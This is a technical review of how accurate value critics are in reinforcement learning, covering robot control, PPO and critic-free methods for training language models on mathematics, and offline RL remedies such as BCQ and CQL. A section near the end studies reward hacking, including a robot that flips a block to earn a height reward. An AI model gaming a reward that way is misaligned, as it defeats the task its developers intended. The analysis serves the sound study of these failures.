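As in Q-learning, these errors do harm only if they differ between actions. If a critic's estimates are 50 too low in every state, the ranking of actions that keep a robot walking doesn't change. Falling over is an exception because it ends the episode, so there are no later estimates to be wrong. The estimated advantage of staying upright is therefore about 42 too low relative to that of falling.

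Except at such endings, the absolute level of an agent's value estimates matters little. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) trained a critic that takes two states and outputs only the difference between their values. PPO agents with this critic performed competitively with standard PPO on 49 Atari games.

Setting λ to 1 would remove the bias, but it usually makes performance worse. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) compared λ = 0.95 with λ = 1 on three simulated robots. With λ = 1, PPO's return was 18% lower on Hopper and more than 40% lower on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The return of a simpler policy-gradient method, with a critic trained for 100 steps per iteration, was only about 10% lower on each. Results varied widely between runs, but in these tasks the extra noise evidently hurt performance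 more than the bias it replaced.

The proof does not apply to methods like DDPG and TD3, whose actors follow the critic's gradient. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) warn in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that a policy optimised against a wrong value function may never explore enough to collect the data needed to correct that function.

### Correcting the bias during training

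Methods like TD3 usually correct for overestimation with a fixed rule, such as taking the lower of two estimates. TQC (Truncated Quantile Critics) allows finer control. It trains several networks, each of which predicts a spread of possible returns instead of a single average, and drops the highest predictions before computing the target. The designer chooses how many to drop. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) tested dropping zero, two or five per network on six simulated robots, and no single choice worked well on all of them.

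Their method, Adaptively Calibrated Critics (ACC), sets the number from the agent's own experience. The agent records the critic's estimate for each state and action it encounters. When the episode ends, it computes the discounted return that actually followed. A parameter β then changes according to

β_new = β_old + α Σ [R(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)]

where R is the observed return, Q̂ is the critic's estimate and α is a step size. The sum covers roughly the last 5,000 state-action pairs, and in practice the method also rescales it by the typical size of the errors. If the estimates average 100 and the returns average 80, the sum is negative and β falls. A lower β means that TQC drops more of its highest predictions, which lowers later targets. If the estimates are too low, the correction runs the other way.

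Even noisy returns give a usable measure of bias when averaged over thousands of pairs. ACC uses the returns only to adjust β slowly, while the critic still learns from bootstrapped targets, which are less noisy.

Dorka and colleagues checked the effect on accuracy by comparing estimates with later returns from the same states, using only estimates made before the critic had trained on those states. Averaged over the six robots, the relative error was lower with ACC than with any of the three fixed settings. The amount of correction ACC applied differed greatly between robots and changed during training, which helps to explain why a fixed rule can overcorrect in one task and undercorrect in another. ACC also let the critic train more often. With four critic updates per environment step, the agents matched the final performance of TD3 and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, a method that also rewards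 the actor for varied behaviour) in less than a third of the steps on five robots, and in about half on the Humanoid.

However, ACC corrects all states through one shared parameter, so it can remove an average bias but can't repair a critic whose estimates are too high in some states and too low in others. Those uneven errors are the ones that change an agent's choices. The comparison also covers only states that the agent visits.

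### Does the 2018 picture still hold?

Agents that perform well in 2025 and 2026 experiments still often have inaccurate critics. The 50% figure does not generalize, however, because measured errors now range from nearly zero to more than 2,000%, depending on the method and the task.

The lowest errors come from training the critic more. Wang and colleagues took the simplest policy-gradient method, which updates its critic once per batch of data, and increased only the number of critic updates. With 50 or more updates per batch, the average error oscillated around zero, and the method matched PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and outperformed it on Ant and Humanoid. They suggest that the critic needs many more updates than the actor because a small policy change can alter a robot's returns sharply, while each update changes the critic's output only slightly. Their result shows that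 poor accuracy isn't inevitable in this family of methods. It doesn't overturn the earlier measurement by Ilyas and colleagues, who measured the size of the error on held-out pairs, because Wang and colleagues averaged signed errors from starting states, where overestimates and underestimates cancel.

Much larger errors appear in TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model of the environment and uses a critic to value the state at the end of the plan. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared its value estimates with average returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with four controls and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% too high on another.

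Lin and colleagues trace the errors to a mismatch in the data. The critic evaluates a policy network, but the planner chooses the actions that enter the training data. If the planner avoids a state that the critic overrates, the agent never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. Planning makes the agent less dependent on the critic, because the first few rewards in each plan come from the model. But their analysis guarantees only that a three-step plan at γ = 0.99 will cut the effect of critic errors by at least 2%. TD-MPC2 also failed to learn good policies on many of the high-dimensional humanoid tasks. Keeping the policy network closer to the planner's recorded actions improved performance substantially, so in this case the critic's inaccuracy did hurt performance.

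Other recent measurements show the same upward bias in different settings. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) reports noticeable overestimation by DDPG in most MuJoCo tasks. A modified version of DDPG kept its estimates mostly below the returns. It earned higher returns than DDPG on several robots, but about the same on the simpler Swimmer and Hopper. *QSIM* (2026) reports that QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, built up a substantial positive bias on StarCraft battle maps.

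Repeating runs from the same state is impractical on physical robots, so *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared a critic's estimates with single observed returns. The critic came from HIL-SERL, a training method in which a person can take over the robot. On segments where the robot was acting poorly, the average overestimate ranged from 0.019 for picking up an object to 0.114 for an insertion task. These errors are modest if success earns a reward of 1, as is common in such tasks. But the test used only successful episodes in which a person had stepped in, so the returns were probably higher than the robot would have earned unaided, and the true overestimates were probably larger than those reported.

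Newer designs try to keep such errors from accumulating. *FlashSAC* (2026), a version of SAC for robots with many joints, limits the size of the critic's weights, internal features and gradients. It cut the time needed to train a humanoid's walking policy from hours to minutes, and the policy then ran on a real robot. Faster and more stable learning is at most indirect evidence of a better critic, because agents have also learned well from poor critics.

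*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) provides the clearest recent test of whether a critic's accuracy predicts performance. Roditis and colleagues trained five methods, including SAC, TD3 and TQC, on four simulated robots and compared each critic with Monte Carlo returns. Their own method, GeZo-SAC, had the largest average error on three of the robots, including Ant and Humanoid. Yet it earned the highest return of the five methods on Ant and the second highest on Humanoid. Its targets are deliberately pessimistic and it almost never overestimated, so its errors must have been mostly underestimates. Roditis and colleagues mention that large errors can coexist with good behaviour if, for example, the critic's estimates are off by the same amount for every action.

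On the third robot, Walker2d, several methods had both smaller errors and higher returns, so accuracy still mattered to some extent. The comparison also overstates some of the errors, because critics in SAC and its variants predict reward plus a bonus for varied actions, while the Monte Carlo reference included only reward and used a version of the policy with no randomness. A more informative test would compute the Monte Carlo reference for several actions from the same state and check whether the critic ranks those actions correctly.

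## How accurate are critics when language models are trained?

A language model can continue the same half-written answer hundreds of times, which makes it practical to compare several actions from the same state. Researchers who ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 found that standard critics' estimates reflect broad differences in the chance of success but barely distinguish good next steps from bad ones.

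### One reward at the end of an answer

When developers train a language model on mathematics or programming, each token it writes counts as an action. The only reward comes at the end, when a checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

Each token leads to exactly one next state, so its advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question that defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The right approach is to find the x for which f(x) = 4, but the model set out to calculate f(4). That step lowered its chance of success by 0.6, and the steps after it made no difference. Most steps in the paper's sample of answers had little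 or no effect on the chance of success.

A critic has to learn these differences from very little information. Each training answer provides one outcome, 0 or 1, and at λ = 1 that outcome is the target for every token in the answer. The critic can learn which steps mattered only by comparing many answers.

Researchers can check a critic against value estimates that are far more precise than the signal that trained it. Averaging the outcomes of 256 continuations from one point gives an estimate with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points.

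### Where PPO's critic fails

Kazemnejad and colleagues computed reference values, each from 256 continuations, while they trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. They compared PPO's critic with their method, VinePPO, which has no critic network and estimates each value by averaging nine fresh continuations.

An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. PPO's critic scored low at first and gradually reached 65%, while the nine-continuation averages scored between 70% and 90% throughout. These percentages overstate the accuracy of both methods. If the true value is 0.5, an average of nine outcomes can never be within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. The high scores for the nine-continuation averages therefore imply that most partial answers were already almost certain to succeed or fail. Even so, PPO's critic often gave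 high values to partial answers that were likely to fail and low values to ones that were likely to succeed.

The critic was worse at ranking possible next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest estimate. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would (20% of the time), and it improved only slightly later.

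The critic's error also grew towards the end of an answer. Prediction ought to be easier there because less remains undecided, and the sampled estimates did become more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises the openings of answers, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later steps.

The usual summary statistic, explained variance, would not have revealed any of this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a critic that always predicts the average scores 0. PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 across all partial answers, a critic with an explained variance of 0.8 has a typical error of about 0.18. That is accurate enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but if the values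 of five possible next steps differ by only 0.05, the critic can easily rank them in the wrong order.

Training improved when VinePPO replaced the critic with estimates from sampled continuations. It reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two thirds of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model, even though each training step took almost five times as long on the smaller model and nearly twice as long on the larger one. Sampling more continuations per estimate gave better results, but even one worked fairly well.

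VinePPO differed from PPO in how it calculated advantages, as well as in the accuracy of its values. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so a token's advantage was the final reward minus the critic's estimate. Every token in a successful answer, including any mistake, got positive credit if the estimate was below 1. VinePPO used the change in sampled value over each step, which gives a mistake negative credit even if the answer later recovers. This calculation needs accurate values, so the result is still evidence against the critic, but it doesn't show how much a more accurate baseline would help by itself.

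Critics for newer models can also be inaccurate. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and tested whether the critic's estimates moved in the right direction within an answer. They took eight answers to each of 64 training questions and estimated the chance of success at nine points in each answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, by sampling 128 continuations from each point. Between neighbouring points, the critic's estimate changed in the same direction as the sampled estimate in 50.3% of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the sampled chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

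Noise in the sampled values pulls any critic's score towards 50%, because a tiny true change may appear with the wrong sign, but it can't pull a score below 50%. The last checkpoint had about 2,000 usable intervals, so chance would account for a deviation of about 1 percentage point, or somewhat more because intervals from the same answer are related. By the end of training, the critic's estimates were probably slightly misleading about the direction of change.

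### Training without a critic

Many groups responded to unreliable critics by removing them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

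The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at the start of the answer, and GRPO uses it as the baseline for every later token, even after a mistake has made success impossible. As with other baselines, its inaccuracy adds noise without changing the direction of the average update. If the batch contains enough answers, a token that appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones will be encouraged more than it is discouraged. However, including the answer's own reward in the group average makes the update slightly smaller, and dividing by σ changes how much weight each question gets.

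Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, say the move away from critics began with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that its developers trained with GRPO. They say the usual reasons for the move are lower memory use, simpler code and unreliable value estimates. The memory saving is large. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 112 gigabytes, including the data its optimiser stores.

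GRPO succeeds on long answers even though it doesn't give each step separate credit. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic still carries information about value. When the training program computes weight updates, it passes signals back from later tokens to earlier ones through the model's attention connections. They prove that, in a simplified model where tokens vary continuously, these signals average to the gradient of the value function, which describes how small changes in the state affect future reward. Real tokens are discrete, so the result is only approximate for language models. The error bound is tightest when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

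### Giving the critic a better start

Other researchers kept the critic and looked for mistakes in its training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model on mathematics problems that need a long chain of written reasoning. With common settings, the model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced part of this collapse to the critic's starting weights. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. So the copy's estimates rise as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each rise produces a positive prediction error, and GAE adds up more of these errors for early tokens than for late ones. The training signal therefore favoured early tokens, and the model stopped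 writing long chains of reasoning.

The usual λ of 0.95 caused a further problem. It nearly removes the real reward from the critic's targets for early tokens, so those targets come almost entirely from the critic's own estimates. The reward's weight shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the reward. After 100 tokens the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

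The remedy, called Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. The first is value pretraining. Before normal training begins, the developers freeze the language model, let it write many answers and train the critic on the outcomes of those answers. Afterwards they keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets but use λ = 0.95 for the actor, whose updates benefit more from lower noise. Yuan and colleagues report that the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. They also argue that using separate settings adds no bias to the actor's update. The critic adds no bias as a baseline, but at λ = 0.95 errors in its later estimates can still bias the update.

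*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both changes and adjusts the actor's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here l is the number of tokens and α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. Either way, the real outcome has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage, whereas a fixed λ of 0.95 would make that weight almost zero. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME with *VAPO*, compared with 5 with ordinary PPO and about 50 with DAPO, which has no critic. *VAPO* combines seven techniques, several of which don't involve the critic, so better value estimates can't account for the whole gain.

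These scores measure the trained language model, so they are only indirect evidence about the critic. Other groups have found much smaller benefits. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), VC-PPO averaged 50.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 50.2%. Wang and colleagues tested VAPO on models of two sizes. With 4 billion parameters, VAPO averaged 32.0%, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. With 8 billion, VAPO averaged 37.6%, PPO 37.5% and GRPO 38.5%. Their PPO runs already used λ = 1, so they did not have the reward-decay problem that VC-PPO and VAPO correct.

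### Adding up evidence token by token

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's output instead. Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), builds on a rule for how a probability of success changes as evidence arrives.

Take a partial answer with value V, and suppose the model adds the token a. Let p₁ be the probability of writing a at this point among continuations that end correct, and p₀ the probability among those that end wrong. By Bayes' rule, the new value is

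V′ = V p₁ / [V p₁ + (1 − V) p₀]

The probability of failure, 1 − V′, has the same denominator, with (1 − V) p₀ on top. Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator:

V′ / (1 − V′) = [V / (1 − V)] × (p₁ / p₀)

The fraction V/(1 − V) is the odds of success, so each token multiplies the odds by p₁/p₀. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log(p₁ / p₀)

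For example, a partial answer with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1. If the next token is one that starts 30% of the continuations that succeed and 10% of those that fail, the odds become 3 and the value rises to 75%. Another token with the same ratio raises the odds to 9 and the value to 90%.

A standard critic produces a separate value estimate at each token. TPPO's critic produces an adjustment at each token, adds up all the adjustments so far and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. Training compares each probability with the final outcome using cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no result. Each adjustment affects all later estimates, so its training signal combines their errors. The method needs no extra continuations or step-by-step labels. But the adjustments are not guaranteed to match the true values of log(p₁/p₀), because the rule describes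 true probabilities and not what a network will learn.

To test the design, Wang and colleagues froze the language model and trained different critics on its answers. TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.7% of cases, and a standard critic with the same loss in 50.7%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. When they counted only changes larger than the standard error of the sampled difference, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%.

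The effect on the trained models was much larger. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A weak PPO baseline can't fully explain these gains, because TPPO also outperformed GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points.

One reason for the mismatch is that a small edge can add up over many updates. A signal that gets the sign right 50.7% of the time is right only 1.4 percentage points more often than it is wrong. At 52.7%, that margin is 5.4 points, nearly four times as large. The test also counts every change equally, so catching a few disastrous mistakes would barely improve a critic's score. The gap widened when actor and critic trained together, with TPPO's critic 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points ahead from the second checkpoint onward, although each critic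 judged answers from its own actor.

The direction test also doesn't measure the level of the critic's estimates, which matters because at λ = 1 the actor's update depends on the outcome minus the estimate. On AIME problems, TPPO's estimates were closer to the sampled values at every position in the answer. In a separate test, a standard critic with the cross-entropy loss led to better scores than ordinary PPO, even though the loss had made almost no difference to the direction test results. TPPO trained with squared error deteriorated early. The gains therefore seem to depend on stable training of the critic as well as on its ability to follow changes in value.

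Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is less convincing. They report that from the second checkpoint onward, TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. But at λ = 1, any value estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage in a correct answer and a negative one in a wrong answer. The sampled reference has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended the same way as the original answer, in which case it is exactly zero and counts as a mismatch. The result therefore depends heavily on how many points in the answers were already settled. PPO's answers apparently had more of these points, since at the last checkpoint the sampled value changed in 49% of intervals for PPO and 68% for TPPO. That 19-point difference is close to the reported gain of 19.4 points, and the two figures are within 2 points at every checkpoint.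 Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from differences between the answers, not from a more accurate critic.

### Critics that reason before scoring

Shan and colleagues suspect that predicting value in a single step is too hard for a standard critic. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, repeating each experiment ten times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied widely between repetitions.

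One explanation for critics' errors comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performs a fixed number of processing steps before it outputs a value estimate. Theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions probably need more sequential steps than that, however large the network is. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives the network more steps. The theory shows that such tasks exist, but not that ordinary mathematics problems are among them, so the evidence for this explanation on those problems comes mainly from experiments.

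The alternative, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), is a language model that reads the partial answer, writes an assessment and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the method converts to a probability. The prompt also includes the actor's size and its recent average reward, because the same partial answer has a higher value for a more capable model. The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5 and then trains by reinforcement learning. If its estimate is v and the outcome is r, its reward is

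1 − (r − v)²

This reward is highest on average when the estimate v equals the true chance of success p. The expected reward is 1 − p(1 − v)² − (1 − p)v², and its slope with respect to v is 2(p − v), which is zero only when v = p.

Shan and colleagues compared this critic with a standard one that also had value pretraining. They measured each critic's mean squared error against sampled values and how often it picked the best of several possible next segments.

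| Test | Standard critic | Generative critic | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, training-type problems | 0.067 | 0.053 | – |
| Squared error, easier problems (MATH-500) | 0.131 | 0.080 | – |
| Squared error, science questions (GPQA) | 0.058 | 0.030 | – |
| Best of 2 segments | 60.4% | 71.1% | 50% |
| Best of 4 segments | 38.8% | 49.2% | 25% |
| Best of 8 segments | 20.4% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

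The generative critic was better on every test, but it was still far from accurate. Its squared error of 0.053 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it failed to pick the best of eight options two times out of three. The standard critic ranked steps better here than in the VinePPO experiments, perhaps because of its pretraining or because the candidates differed more.

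GPT-5's general ability did not make up for its lack of training on the particular actor. Even with the information about the actor in its prompt, its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the fully trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 could presumably solve many of the problems itself, but the task was to predict how often a weaker model would solve them.

GenAC's better critic improved final scores modestly. GenAC averaged 51.9% on the six benchmarks, 1.5 points more than VC-PPO and 1.7 more than GRPO, and its lead was still growing late in training. Each GenAC iteration needed about 2.1 times as much computation as a standard PPO iteration.

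### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues argue that most comparisons between PPO and GRPO are inconclusive because they use only one batch size (the number of answers or episodes per update). They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, at many batch sizes. The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, and command-line tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model.

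Their explanation concerns the direction of the actor's update. The true gradient is the direction in which a small change to the actor raises the expected reward fastest. For an update based on B answers, the expected cosine of the angle to the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The alignment c is the cosine for the method's average update, without noise. The noise scale ν is the variance of the update from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average update. Noise makes the update about √(1 + ν/B) times longer but adds no progress in the right direction on average, so the cosine shrinks by the same factor.

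Larger batches reduce ν/B but leave c unchanged. A critic usually lowers ν, but bootstrapping from its inaccurate estimates also lowers c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, PPO with heavy bootstrapping has c = 0.6 and ν = 400, and PPO with light bootstrapping has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,500. The formula then gives these cosines:

| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
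|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Setting the expressions for PPO and GRPO equal and solving for B gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

The subscripts P and G stand for PPO and GRPO. With heavy bootstrapping, the critic stays useful up to a batch size of (0.36 × 2,000 − 1 × 400) / (1 − 0.36) = 320 / 0.64 = 500. With light bootstrapping, the limit is 305 / 0.0975, or about 3,100. A better-aligned critic therefore stays useful up to larger batches.

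The training runs broadly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At 4,096, GRPO and the two PPO versions with lighter bootstrapping scored 48.1% to 48.2%, while the heavily bootstrapped version scored 46.9%. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The terminal results come from only one training run per setting.

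On longer tasks, the critic kept its advantage up to larger batch sizes. On Pendulum, a simulated pole-balancing problem, GRPO, which has no critic, overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5-step episodes, 256 with 25-step episodes and 65,536 with 200-step episodes. In longer episodes, one reward covers more actions, which makes each sample noisier.

The choice also depends on how much computation each method needs. On the terminal tasks, PPO at a batch size of 128 matched GRPO at 512 with about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 versus 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation because it had no critic to train.

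Wei and colleagues checked the formula directly only on the two control problems, where it predicted the measured cosines with median errors of 0.003 and 0.015. The link is weaker for language models, because their optimisers change the direction of the update and some training answers come from slightly older versions of the model. The formula also describes only a single update, while PPO and GRPO can follow different paths over hundreds of updates.

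In the mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues normally gave the critic the reference answer and a worked solution, which the actor never received. They compared this critic, under light bootstrapping, with one that lacked the extra information. At the last token of an answer, the better-informed critic explained 97% of the variance in returns and the other explained 53%, yet the trained models' average benchmark scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Near the start of an answer, the two critics were almost equally accurate, so the extra information improved accuracy mainly near the end, when the actor had few decisions left to make.

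## What happens when an agent optimises against its own value estimates?

When an agent looks for the action with the highest value estimate, it tends to find actions whose estimates are too high. Its predicted return then rises while its actual return stalls or falls. This failure, called critic exploitation, can look like reward hacking, but a remedy for one may not fix the other.

### A wrong reward or a wrong critic

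Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the reward, so it can occur even when the critic's estimates are accurate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should stack blocks and whose reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. The robot can earn that reward by turning the block upside down. A critic that predicts a high return for flipping the block is correct, and a more accurate critic would only help the robot learn to do it sooner.

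In critic exploitation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to choose actions that its critic overestimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes an agent trained on a million recorded steps from an expert controller for the simulated Hopper robot. The reward was the robot's usual one, and the recording showed how to earn it. But the critic gave higher estimates to actions the expert had not taken, so the agent soon switched to those actions and failed to learn the task.

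Comparing the return the critic predicts, the return the agent gets, and the agent's performance on the intended task helps tell the failures apart. A predicted return far above the actual one suggests that the agent is exploiting the critic's errors. If the two returns agree but the agent still fails at the task, the reward is misspecified.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the average return of policy π under the intended reward, and J′(π) for its average return under the proxy, the reward the agent actually receives. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π₁ and π₂ such that

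J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the intended return, which is a very strict condition. If the set of policies includes all small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the intended reward does or give them all the same return. Other unhackable proxies are possible only in restricted sets, such as a finite list of policies.

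*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same test to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Such a model is exploitable if it ranks the worse of two policies above the better one, which is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A critic's predictions can misrank policies in the same way.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition this strict cannot distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. It also counts a proxy as hackable even if no training run would reach the bad pair. Opryshko and colleagues therefore apply the test to single policy updates, and count an update as reward hacking if it raises the measured return and lowers the intended one.

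### Learning from a fixed dataset

Fujimoto and colleagues were studying offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, so the Hopper agent could not try its new actions during training. Developers use this method when trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

Suppose an offline agent's dataset contains two actions for some state, worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the critic has learned both values correctly. A third action, worth 0, never appears in the data, but the critic extrapolates from similar inputs and predicts 1.5, so the policy picks it. An agent that could act would lower this estimate by trying the action. Each attempt would return 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate would fall below 1.0 after four attempts (1.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.98). The offline agent never tries the action, so the estimate stays at 1.5. Bootstrapping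 also spreads the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.9 and no intermediate reward, the preceding state gets a target of 1.35 instead of 0.9.

An equally large error in the other direction would do no harm here, because the policy would not choose an action with an estimate of −1.5. So even if the network's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the policy mostly acts on the ones that are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues call the underlying mistake extrapolation error.

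In one revealing experiment, researchers trained two Hopper agents at the same time, with the same algorithm (DDPG) and the same data. Only one agent chose the actions that produced the data, so the other could not test its own value estimates by acting on them. This second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. More varied data did not solve the problem, since an agent trained on a million steps recorded with heavy random exploration still had unstable estimates and performed poorly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on several Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on fixed data did worse than the policy that had collected it.

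Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the agent can choose. A generative model trained on the recorded data proposes similar actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. In the three-action example, BCQ would compare only the first two actions and take the one worth 1.0. In the robot experiments, it matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data on every task. It also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, so it did more than imitate.

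### Pessimistic critics

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the actor free and changed the critic. Their method, CQL, trains the critic to minimise

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared prediction error)

The first term lowers the estimates of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, and α sets its strength. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the term mostly affects unrecorded actions because the prediction error ties only the estimates of recorded actions to observed rewards.

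In the example, the estimate of 1.5 for the third action keeps falling until the policy has all but abandoned that action. For each recorded action, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

Q = y − α(π/p − 1)

where y is the observed return, π is the policy's probability of taking the action and p is the action's share of the data. Suppose each recorded action makes up half of the data, and the policy now takes the better one 90% of the time. With α = 0.1, the estimates settle at 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 and 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The second is too high, but the policy's average estimate is 0.916, below its true value of 0.98. Kumar and colleagues proved that this holds generally: with a large enough α, the critic is very unlikely to overestimate the policy as a whole, though it may overestimate single actions.

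Too much pessimism pulls the policy back towards the mixture of actions in the data, which is harmful if the data are poor. With α = 0.2, the same formula gives 0.84 for the better action and 0.96 for the worse one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behaviour in the data rose.

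Kumar and colleagues compared each critic's prediction with the return its policy earned on three Hopper datasets. The table gives the prediction minus the actual return. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data. The middle columns use the lowest estimate from several critics.

| Dataset | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,000 | +66 |
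| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,500 | +1,400 |
| Medium | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

TD3 corrects for overestimation by taking the lower of two value estimates, which works reasonably well when an agent can collect new data. Here the agent could not, and even 20 critics were not enough, probably because networks trained on the same record can all overestimate the value of the same unrecorded actions.

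CQL's advantage depended on the data. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour for Walker2d, it scored 91.1 on a scale where an expert scores about 100, and none of the five alternatives scored above 2.7. When all the data came from a single policy, CQL usually scored about the same as the best alternative.

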